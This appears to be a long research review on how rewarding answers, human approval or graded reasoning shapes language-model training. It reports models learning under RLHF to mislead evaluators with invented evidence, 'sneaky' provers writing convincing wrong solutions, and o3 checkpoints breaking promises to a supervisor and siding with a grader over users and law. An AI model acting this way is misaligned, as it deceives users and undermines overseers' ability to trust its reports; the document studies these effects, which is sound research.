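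The theorem also helps to explain the less encouraging results. If a model can solve a puzzle without its trace, $a$ and $b$ are about equal, and the pressure towards sound reasoning disappears. The same can happen on hard problems. The published rates for Claude Opus 4.7 imply that about 43% of its shortcut solutions were right, compared with 42% of its clean ones. These figures are only suggestive, because they pool many questions and the theorem applies to one at a time. But if shortcuts succeed as often as clean derivations, rewarding correct answers does little to favour the derivations.

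### If only the answer matters

For someone who wants only the answer, a reasoning trace that the model doesn't use mainly wastes time and money. They could stop the reasoning early or train the model to answer directly. The exception is a task where reasoning would have helped but the model never learned to use it, which may be why accuracy stayed near 30% on the eight puzzle tasks.

An unreadable trace matters more when the answer is hard to check. Anyone can check a completed sudoku without knowing how the model solved it. With a diagnosis or a long calculation, following the reasoning may be the only practical way to find a mistake before acting on the answer.

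Shortcuts are harder to judge. If a model has been right on 80% of a representative set of questions, that figure includes the times its guesses failed, so a user with similar questions can rely on it. The figure is less reliable for unfamiliar questions. For example, a model that identifies a salt by recalling a common one and checking one number can fail when two salts fit the number or the right one is obscure.

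Forbidding shortcuts didn't help much on hard questions. Ren and colleagues told three models to commit to a method in advance and to decline if they couldn't complete a rigorous derivation. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the questions. They got about 43% of the questions they answered right, barely more than without the instruction. With a milder instruction, which allowed searching where the problem called for it, accuracy was 39.8% overall and about 46% on answered questions. The milder instruction could suit someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

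## What rewarding human approval does to correctness

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers often reward the responses that people approve of. They usually do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's judgments provides the reward. The model being trained may then get better at winning approval without getting better at the task.

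In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported that this happened to two small models under what they described as standard training. Other researchers have since found serious faults in part of the experiment.

### Correctness, approval and a stand-in for approval

The study separates three quantities that people often treat as one:

- **True correctness:** whether the answer matches the key, or the program passes every test.
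- **Human approval:** whether a person with limited time believes the output is correct.
- **Training reward:** an automatic stand-in for human approval, which developers use because training needs far more judgments than people can supply.

The model trains only on scores from a reward model, which stands in for human judgment. People tend to approve of assertive and flattering responses, and raters of forecasts gave too much credit to long ones. A reward model that learns from such judgments will probably share these weaknesses, so a model that exploits it may mislead people too. Not every exploit misleads people, though, since some look absurd to a human reader. An earlier summarization model, for example, scored well on an automatic measure with summaries that people could barely read.

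A rise in approval can be good or bad news. If $c$ is the share of outputs that are correct, $t$ the share of correct outputs that people accept, and $f$ the share of wrong outputs that they accept, then

$$\text{approval} = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are right and people accept 60% of those. If the false approval rate $f$, the share of wrong answers that people accept, rises from 41% to 65%, overall approval rises from about 50% to about 63%, although the model gets no more answers right.

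### Two tasks against the clock

The first task used questions from QuALITY, whose passages average 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The second task used programming problems from APPS, which average 34 tests each. Both models had 7 billion parameters.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. The "task-specific" one was trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the "general" one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for those. People in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of .59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the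 .63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

Human evaluators then judged outputs from the models before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers to the questions. These evaluators could consult the passage but had three minutes per question, too little time to read all of it. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups had passed a practice round that removed careless evaluators, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

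| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than chance. The false approval rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 per comparison, so the increase in false approvals can't come from the trained model failing on different questions.

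The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier. Error rates rose for most evaluators (71% to 90%, depending on the case), not just a few gullible ones.

The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more relevant and its arguments more consistent. On a question about open-access journals, the trained version supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

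The programs written after training were harder to read. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written before training passed 58.1% of the full set of tests, and the one written after training passed only 32.6%. The evaluator spotted the missing condition in the first program because its code was clearly organized. The evaluator couldn't follow the second program, so they wrote three tests for it and accepted it when it passed them.

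### The same models trained on correctness

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues replaced the stand-in with true correctness. The question-answering model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. People evaluated the results on 160 of the original 250 questions for each task.

Rewarding correctness produced more correct answers in both tasks. Human approval rose only slightly or fell. The false approval rate, which is how often people approved wrong answers, increased much less than it had under the approval-based rewards.

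The explanations did not improve. On the questions, the reward did not depend on the model's argument, and evaluators generally found the arguments unconvincing and tended to mark themselves as unsure. In programming, where the answer evaluators inspect is the program itself, they became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the program was correct.

This is the most direct comparison in this literature between rewarding approval and rewarding correctness, because the models and tasks were the same for both rewards. How much we can conclude from it depends on what information the models and graders had.

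### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran that study's question-answering code with the general reward model. They reproduced the original pattern, in which the training reward rose and accuracy didn't. But the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The published starting model already answered "B" to 88.5% of questions.

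The code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. During training, the reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's response, not the story. The model usually didn't have enough information to find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't check it, so persuasion was the main way to earn more reward.

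The faults in the programming task were milder. The code cut off 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code, which could also explain why the programs were unreadable. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect in that task.

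They corrected one experiment, which used questions and the general reward model. They gave both the model and the grader the full story, which required a newer model that could take in longer texts, and changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

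The further run undermines part of the researchers' conclusion. They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but they saw no reward hacking in this run, where the same information was missing. The new model or the new prompts must also have mattered, and the researchers didn't test those separately. They also count a result as reward hacking only if accuracy falls. A model whose accuracy stays near chance could still be learning to persuade people, and they didn't run the new human study needed to find out.

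Chandna and colleagues agree that rewarding human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that misleading behavior has already appeared in deployed systems trained on their users' feedback. But they object that the experiment reveals little about how often it happens in standard RLHF, where developers hire people to judge responses.

The original researchers stood by their claim, replying that flawed supervision was part of the design and that they had never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the models to deceive people. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also said that truncating inputs is common in popular training software, though they accepted that people could disagree about which flaws count as unintended.

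The point about limited time is partly valid, because three minutes is too short to read the story. But the evaluators could look up a quotation, and the reward model could not. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model also had help, including a tool that verified quotations. A developer who noticed that truncation left a reading-comprehension model with only a tenth of each story would normally fix it. An appendix table in the original paper lists the inputs without a story, but the paper doesn't discuss the consequences.

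### What remains of the two studies

People accepted far more wrong answers to the questions after training, and that result still stands. It measures the effect of rewarding a poorly informed model with the approval of a poorly informed grader. That can happen in practice, for instance when users ask about documents that neither they nor the model has read properly. But the figures of 65.1% and 70.2% are not estimates of what RLHF does when the model and grader have the information they need.

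The correction shows that an approval-based reward can greatly improve accuracy when both can read the source. It doesn't show what happened to the false approval rate. The corrected model still got about 28% of the questions wrong, and people may have found those wrong answers either more or less convincing than before.

The programming result has held up better, but its training reward was an unusual kind of approval. It came from a program that imitated how people check code and, like the weak checker in the train puzzles, tested too little of the task.

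The appendix comparison shares some of these faults. The paper describes no change to the inputs, so the question-answering model rewarded for correctness probably saw the same shortened stories. If it correctly answered every question that its shortened story could settle and guessed the rest, it would score only about 57%. The reward was unaffected, because the answer key was right whether or not the model had seen the evidence.

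The shortened stories probably affected both versions, so they can't by themselves explain why one misled people so much more than the other. The difference came from the reward, but the approval-based reward was a poor example of its kind. For the questions, it came from a judge who hadn't read the story, so comparing it with an answer key is unfair to human judges in general. The programming comparison is cleaner. Both versions presumably had the same cut descriptions and length limit, but one version's reward depended on two easy tests and the other's on all the tests.

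### Right answers that people can't check

In the appendix experiment, rewarding correctness had the side effect of producing unconvincing explanations. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this side effect directly in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The information a second reader needed was hard to find in these solutions, whereas it was sometimes missing from the traces in the previous section.

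The researchers then gave solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. The contractors were slower and less accurate on solutions from the trained model than on those from its starting version. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors. The problem was worst on questions the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

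To make solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues trained a much smaller model, the "verifier", to predict whether a solution was correct. They instructed the large model, the "prover", to play one of two roles. Both roles earned rewards for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. After each round they trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so that tricks that had fooled earlier verifiers stopped working.

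The reward that worked best compares each solution's verifier score with the average for the prover's other attempts at the same problem. If $V'$ is the difference, the helpful role earns:

| | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Score above average | $V'$ | $-V'$ |
| Score at or below average | −1 | −1 |

A correct solution with a below-average score gets −1, the same as a wrong one. The prover therefore has to write correct solutions that a weaker model can recognize as correct. In the sneaky role, the entries in the top row change places.

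Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge. By the end, people could check them as well as they could check the starting model's solutions. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained on answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax.

The sneaky solutions also became more convincing. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky solution gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three and charged each person $100 instead of $75. The later steps followed correctly from the wrong figure. People got worse at judging such solutions as the rounds went on, but this result comes from a small pilot in which ten people saw the rounds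 in order, so they may have been getting tired.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, which is close to rewarding approval alone. They ran each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right, then trained a new verifier on the prover's failures. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, and some verifiers eventually prevented the collapse for as long as the researchers trained against them. But the pilot found no clear sign that people could judge these solutions any better. The approval reward was safer when the verifier kept learning from known answers, so it still depended on an answer key.

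The size of the legibility tax may be specific to this experiment, which used one fairly easy set of problems and gave the contractors very little time. The prover also had to solve each problem and explain the solution in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that one model could solve the problem in whatever way works best, and a second could rewrite the solution for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) develops this idea by training a "translator" to turn a fixed model's solutions into a form that weaker models can check.

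Using a separate translator might also be safer, because it leaves the model's original reasoning alone. Grading reasoning traces can change how they look without changing what the model does, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that pressure on the reasoning itself could make a model more likely to hide its intentions.

### Siding with the grader

A model that tries to please its grader behaves exactly like one that tries to do the task, as long as the grader rewards the right things. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about their grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training.

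They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described an automatic grader at OpenAI that rewards finishing the task at any cost, and company leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. This contrast matters because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might infer that everyone else wants the same thing.

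Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The copy given this belief kept its promises even though its documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. Honest behavior in a safety test might therefore show only what the model thinks the test rewards. In a second task, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, the late version was again much more sensitive than the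 early one to what it believed the grader rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and European law, though the trend was strong on some sets and weak or mixed on others. When the conflict in the documents was between two of those other authorities, the models' behavior changed comparatively little over training.

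The documents described the grader as an automatic program, so replacing human judges with programs may not stop a model from learning to please its grader. The researchers suspect that rewarding outcomes is the main cause of this tendency. But the evidence comes from a single training run, and training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers also didn't compare different kinds of grader, so they can't tell whether human approval would have made the tendency stronger or weaker.

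## Rewards that combine answer checks with reasoning grades

Answer checks and judges make different mistakes, so using both might cancel out some of the errors. An equal mix of accuracy and process scores worked fairly well for human forecasters. For models, the result depends heavily on the method of combining the two signals, and some combinations did worse than the answer check alone.

### Miracle steps

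Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained by rewarding only correct answers. Four annotators sorted its solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning into six types. In one type, which they call a miracle step, the correct expression suddenly appears after invalid or disconnected steps that don't lead to it.

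One problem was to find all pairs of functions on the positive integers that satisfy a complicated equation. The model tried two pairs that failed. It then wrote that it would take a different approach and substituted f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, which is the right answer, without giving a reason for choosing that pair. It checked the equation only for n = 1 and wrote that no other solution existed.

To find out how the model could do this, the researchers made it answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. Across four collections of problems, these included the right one 33% to 73% of the time. On the AIME competition, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% for those with other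 flawed-but-correct solutions. The researchers suspect that the model had memorized some answers before this training began, and an answer check would reward those as much as derived ones. They acknowledge that their evidence for memorization is only a correlation.

### A rubric for every problem

Mang and colleagues wanted a reward that depended on the missing derivation. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a separate 10-point rubric for each of about 9,000 training problems. They told it to use criteria that a grader can observe in the solution, avoid vague terms such as "rigor", and make the rubric fair to any valid method.

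The sample problem in the instructions is to prove that four given points form a square. The sample rubric gives 1 point for stating the goal and strategy, 6 for calculating the necessary properties, and 3 for drawing the conclusion from them. A solution that shows only that the four sides are equal can't get full marks, because the shape could be a rhombus.

Gemini then scored sample solutions against the rubrics, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter grader to reproduce Gemini's scores. The grader reads the problem, the rubric and the solution, writes an analysis, and gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which is divided by 10 to produce the reward. The share of solutions that were flawed despite a correct answer fell from 98.2% at a score of 0 to 17.6% at a score of 10, so the grader was informative but still gave full marks to some flawed solutions.

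### What the rubric grade changed

The researchers trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, rewarding one only for right answers and the other only with the rubric grade, so the main experiment doesn't add the two signals together. They had also used the known answers to filter the problems, discarding those where Gemini's own answer disagreed.

The table shows how many AIME 2024 problems each model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. The middle column is calculated from the published gaps between the two measures.

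| Reward in training | Right answer | Right answer with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | about 58% | 26.7% |
| Rubric grade | about 84% | 62.6% |

The rubric-trained model also did better on the other three problem sets. Miracle steps fell 71%, from 175 to 50. Cases where the model ignored a necessary condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

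The researchers left flawed solutions with a perfect rubric score from Gemini out of the 71% figure, because the rubric could not have corrected them. But a model that had learned to satisfy rubrics without reasoning soundly would write such solutions, so the figure doesn't measure that problem.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the grader, and judged which test solutions were sound. A comparison with human annotators found no sign that Gemini favored the rubric-trained model. It wrongly accepted 1 of that model's 153 flawed solutions and 8 of the answer-trained model's 152, and it wrongly rejected about a sixth of each model's sound solutions.

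The reason rubric training worked is less clear. The grader had learned from Gemini, a much stronger model, and the researchers considered it too expensive to test whether learning from Gemini without rubrics would have worked as well. The rubric also gives partial marks to wrong answers, so a small model can learn from problems it never solves. Some of the increase in right answers may come from that extra feedback rather than sounder reasoning.

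### Three ways to combine the signals

Suppose a model writes four solutions to one problem, and a grader scores the reasoning in each from 0 to 1 (the grades here are invented). The last four columns show each solution's advantage in GRPO, where a positive advantage makes a solution more likely in future.

| Solution | Answer | Grade | Answer only | Adding | Gating | PROGRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
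| Sound | Right | 0.9 | +1.00 | +1.40 | +1.63 | +1.90 |
| Miracle step | Right | 0.3 | +1.00 | −0.23 | 0.00 | +1.30 |
| Fluent | Wrong | 0.8 | −1.00 | +0.23 | −0.82 | −0.70 |
| Muddled | Wrong | 0.2 | −1.00 | −1.40 | −0.82 | −1.30 |

**Adding** takes a weighted sum of the answer reward and the grade. The table gives the answer reward a quarter of the weight and the grade three quarters, a mixture that Mang and colleagues tried in a side experiment. The fluent wrong solution then gets 0.6 and the solution with the miracle step gets 0.475, so training encourages the wrong answer and discourages the right one. With these grades, the wrong solution scores higher whenever the grade has more than two thirds of the weight.

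A smaller weight on the grade helps only if the group contains both right and wrong answers. If all four answers are wrong, their rewards differ only in the grade. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks along with the weight, so a weight of 1% has the same effect as one of 100%. The fluent solution would get an advantage of about +0.82 either way.

**Gating** multiplies the reasoning grade by the answer check, so the grade counts only when the answer is right. Every wrong solution gets zero, the lowest possible reward, so its advantage can never be positive. In this example, the reward for the solution with the miracle step equals the group average, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. But the model learns nothing when all its answers are wrong, and the two wrong solutions get the same penalty even though one may have been nearly right.

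**PROGRS** compares the grades of wrong solutions only with each other. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, start from the ordinary answer-only advantage and add a bonus:

$$A = A_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \times \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right} \\ s - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

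Here $s$ is the solution's grade, $\bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average grade of the wrong solutions in the group, and $\lambda$ (1 in the table) sets the strength of the bonus. The bonuses for the wrong solutions in a group add up to zero.

The researchers give an example in which the task is to find the largest possible value of

$$\frac{wx+xy+yz}{w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2}$$

for positive numbers. The answer is about 0.809, but the model assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 0.75. Its argument was orderly and earned a grade of 0.736. The average for wrong solutions was 0.643, so PROGRS gives it a bonus of 0.093 instead of 0.736.

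PROGRS can still encourage a fluent wrong solution when right answers are rare. If only one answer in 16 is right, each wrong solution starts with an advantage of about −0.26, and a grade 0.3 above the wrong solutions' average would raise that to +0.04. If every answer is wrong, any above-average grade earns a positive advantage. That may be useful if the grader recognizes nearly right solutions, but it is harmful if the grader mainly responds to fluency.

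PROGRS also doesn't discourage miracle steps. It adds the full grade to right answers, so even the poorly graded one in the table gets a larger advantage than it would from the answer check alone. Comparing right solutions with each other would have lowered that advantage to +0.70, but Rezaei Ravari and colleagues report that such comparisons reduced performance in early tests.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with eight responses per problem scored 74.9% on 500 problems from the MATH collection, compared with 68.4% for a version trained only on answers. A third version, which used the same grades but left out the comparison among wrong solutions, scored 67.8%. On a set of olympiad problems, this third version was again slightly below answer-only training, at 30.8% compared with 31.3%, but it did better than answer-only training on three of the other four sets.

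With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS scored higher on MATH (81.5% to 77.3%), but one of the answer-only versions scored higher on the AMC competition (66% to 57%) and slightly higher on both years of AIME.

### Paying for a plan that helps

A grader can overrate a plan that reads well but doesn't help solve the problem. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, TraceLift, to prevent this. The model in training, the planner, writes only the reasoning. A second model, the executor, reads the problem and the plan and produces the answer or program. The executor stays fixed during training.

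The researchers measure a plan's "uplift" by running the executor three times with the plan and three times without it, and subtracting one success rate from the other. The reward is

$$R = 0.5\,v + 0.5\,g\,u$$

where $v$ is 1 if the executor's result is right and 0 if it is wrong, $g$ is a grade for the plan from 0 to 1, and $u$ is the uplift. Suppose the executor succeeds once in three tries without the plan and three times with it. The uplift is 2/3, and a plan graded 0.9 earns 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A plan that changes nothing earns nothing for its grade. If a plan makes the executor do worse, the uplift is negative, and a high grade makes the penalty larger. Polished but misleading plans therefore lose the most.

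This method measures usefulness without asking the reader for an opinion. Karger and colleagues similarly proposed scoring forecasting rationales by how much they improved readers' forecasts.

Han and colleagues trained a reasoning grader on 6,000 problems. Each problem came with one good piece of reasoning and several copies with a deliberate error, such as a wrong operation or a missing case. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter planner's average scores on four programming tests.

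| Reward for the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.49% |
| Answer check alone | 52.28% |
| Answer check plus the grade, ignoring uplift | 51.55% |
| Full reward, with a general model as judge | 51.54% |
| Full reward, with the trained grader | 54.89% |

Simply adding the grade did slightly worse than leaving it out, and so did replacing the trained grader with a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model that used the same rubric. That model gave full marks to 95.5% of the plans in a sample, so its grades hardly distinguished one plan from another. This is evidence against using a small, lenient judge, but a stronger one might have done better.

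Differences of a point or less in this table may be noise. Measuring uplift with five executor runs instead of three should be more accurate, but it lowered the average from 54.89% to 53.18%. The researchers suggest that more averaging weakens the differences between plans, but ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the drop. The gain over answer-only training is more convincing because it appeared in all three model families tested, at 2.0 to 2.6 points in programming and 0.8 to 4.5 in mathematics.

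### Checking claims instead of grading them

A program can check some of the claims in a model's reasoning, so no opinion is needed to grade them. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* calls this verifiable process supervision and tests it mainly on chess. The researchers first taught models to write about candidate moves in a fixed format, so that a program could find each claim. A trace might include the claims that a move captures a pawn, that play would probably continue in a certain way, and that Black's chance of winning is 87%. The program checks these claims against the rules and the analysis of Stockfish, a very strong chess engine.

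The total reward is the score for the claims plus the reward for the chosen move. Some kinds of claims are much harder to get right than others, so the method keeps shifting weight towards the kinds the model most often gets wrong.

The table compares this with answer-only training from the same starting point. In chess, a trace is consistent if the model plays the move it rated most likely to win. In GSM8K, a trace is consistent if the final answer matches the conclusion of the working.

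| Task and model | Accuracy: answers only | Accuracy: claims checked too | Consistency: answers only | Consistency: claims checked too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | 53.4% | 53.6% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| Chess, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.1% | 54.5% | 31.2% | 98.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | 76.0% | 76.3% | 62.1% | 88.9% |

After answer-only training, the Llama model contradicted its own analysis in more than two thirds of positions. Checking the claims fixed this but made almost no difference to accuracy. The rewards for causal importance and sufficiency similarly improved the traces of puzzle-solving models but left accuracy about the same.

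The reasoning scores come from the same kinds of checks that training rewarded, so some improvement was expected. The improvement is still meaningful because persuasive writing can't make a false claim about a chess position pass the check. On GSM8K, the share of correct arithmetic steps rose from 65.8% to 90.5%. The method can only check claims that its designers anticipated, and a trace may still fail to justify its conclusion even if all its claims are true.

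### When the grade adds little or does harm

Rubric grades don't reliably improve on a good answer check. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares answer-only training with a common method that combines the answer check and rubric scores into one reward for the whole response. Across six mathematics tests, adding rubric scores raised average accuracy by 1.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.75 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. Adding them raised the score on one of four programming tests, made no difference on another, and lowered the scores on the other two by 1.2 and 2.1 points.

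The 8-billion-parameter model trained this way also seemed to get stuck. On AIME 2025, it looped in 48.1% of its responses, for example by restarting the solution or correcting itself more than 20 times. Those responses were right 24% of the time, and the rest 53%. Xie and colleagues attribute the looping to the rubric, which they say rewards visible effort. But the untrained model looped even more often, in 56.8% of responses, and they give no figure for the answer-trained model. The number of self-correcting phrases changed more clearly, rising from about 1 per response before training to 25 after it.

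To fix this, they attach each rubric item to a specific step and compare that step with the same-numbered step in other responses. This raised average accuracy on the mathematics tests to 72.5%, from 69.0% with a single rubric reward and 67.3% when only answers were rewarded. It also cut looping to 26.5%.

The comparison between responses was essential. Without it, a rubric item earned credit even if every response satisfied it, and the model learned to put its whole solution into "Step 1", where it could earn all the credit at once. Average accuracy fell to 56.8%, more than ten points below answer-only training, even though the reward still included the answer check.

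*VeriGate* uses step grades only when every answer in the group is wrong, which limits the damage a grader can do. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 41.6% on the 500 MATH problems, compared with 39.8% for ordinary GRPO and 14.2% for a reward based on step grades alone. However, an improved version of GRPO that used no grades scored 44.4%.

The paper's headline gains, about 20% for this model and 12% for a larger one, need careful interpretation because they are averages of relative improvements on six tests. Most of the 12% comes from AIME, where the score rose from 6.67% to 10%, a difference of one correct answer out of 30 problems.

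### What the grading costs

An answer check takes almost no compute, but most of these methods run another model on every response. PROGRS used a grader with 7 billion parameters to train a model with 1.5 billion, and Rezaei Ravari and colleagues acknowledge that their efficiency figures don't fully count the grader's compute. They also compared PROGRS with answer-only training that used twice as many responses per problem, and PROGRS still scored higher on all six tests with the smaller model. This comparison is fairer than those in most of these studies, though the extra responses may not match all the compute the grader uses.

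TraceLift needs three executor runs for each plan, and for each problem another three without a plan. A group of eight plans for one problem would therefore take 27 runs and eight grades. Xie and colleagues used a 20-billion-parameter judge on every response. If their batch size of 128 counts problems, 200 training steps with eight responses per problem would take about 205,000 judgments.

Rubrics can reduce some of this computation. Mang and colleagues needed only one request to Gemini to write each rubric, although they also used Gemini to score the grader's training examples. They estimate that having Gemini grade the steps directly would have taken about 200 requests per problem. Their grader was still as large as the model being trained.

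Checking claims with a program takes much less compute during training, but someone has to build the checker and obtain the facts. For chess, the researchers ran Stockfish on every training position in advance.

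## Grading mathematical proofs

A program can check a final answer or a claim about a chess position by comparing it with a reference, but a proof in ordinary language usually has no such reference. If the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the question already states the conclusion, and both good and bad responses end with it, so the grader has to judge the reasoning. Developers of step graders for numerical problems could at least test them against an answer key, but developers of proof graders need experts to test theirs.

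Researchers have tried two ways to grade proofs. One is to train a model to judge them, and the other is to have the model that writes the proof use a formal language that a program can check.

### Grading the grader

Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek took the first approach in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted flawed ones as valid. The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that require a proof, had a model attempt them, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of the attempts. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

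They then used GRPO to train a grader, called the verifier, that reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the reward is $1 - |s' - s|$. As with forecasts, penalizing the absolute distance discourages hedging. If the expert's score could be either 0 or 1, the verifier earns more on average by giving the likelier score than by giving 0.5.

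The larger problem is that this reward ignores the verifier's reasons. It could give a bad proof the right score of 0 while citing a fault that doesn't exist, which is a flawed-but-correct solution to the task of grading. So experts also scored some of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, on those scores. It checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the verdict. The verifier's reward became

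$$R_{\text{verifier}} = (1 - |s' - s|) \times m$$

where $m$ is the meta-verifier's score for the analysis, so a right verdict based on invented faults now earns little or nothing. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verdicts stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier measured that improvement itself, though, so some of it may reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

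### Rewarding a prover for admitting faults

The model that writes the proofs, the prover, also has to grade its own work. Shao and colleagues added this requirement because the prover tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults in them. Its reward is

$$R_{\text{prover}} = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the prover's own score for it, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment.

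| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The prover loses reward if it labels a bad proof as correct. It also can't do well by writing bad proofs and labeling them as bad, because that earns at most 0.24, while a correct proof earns at least 0.76.

But the formula rewards the prover for agreeing with the verifier, which encourages honesty only when the verifier is right. If the prover notices a fatal flaw that the verifier misses, it could earn 1 by claiming the proof is perfect, but would earn 0.76 by admitting the flaw.

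The verifier therefore has to improve along with the prover. Shao and colleagues had it analyze each new proof many times and the meta-verifier vote on every reported fault. A proof got a low label if enough analyses reported faults that the meta-verifier confirmed, and a label of 1 if none did. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels entirely replaced human ones. The researchers report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figures.

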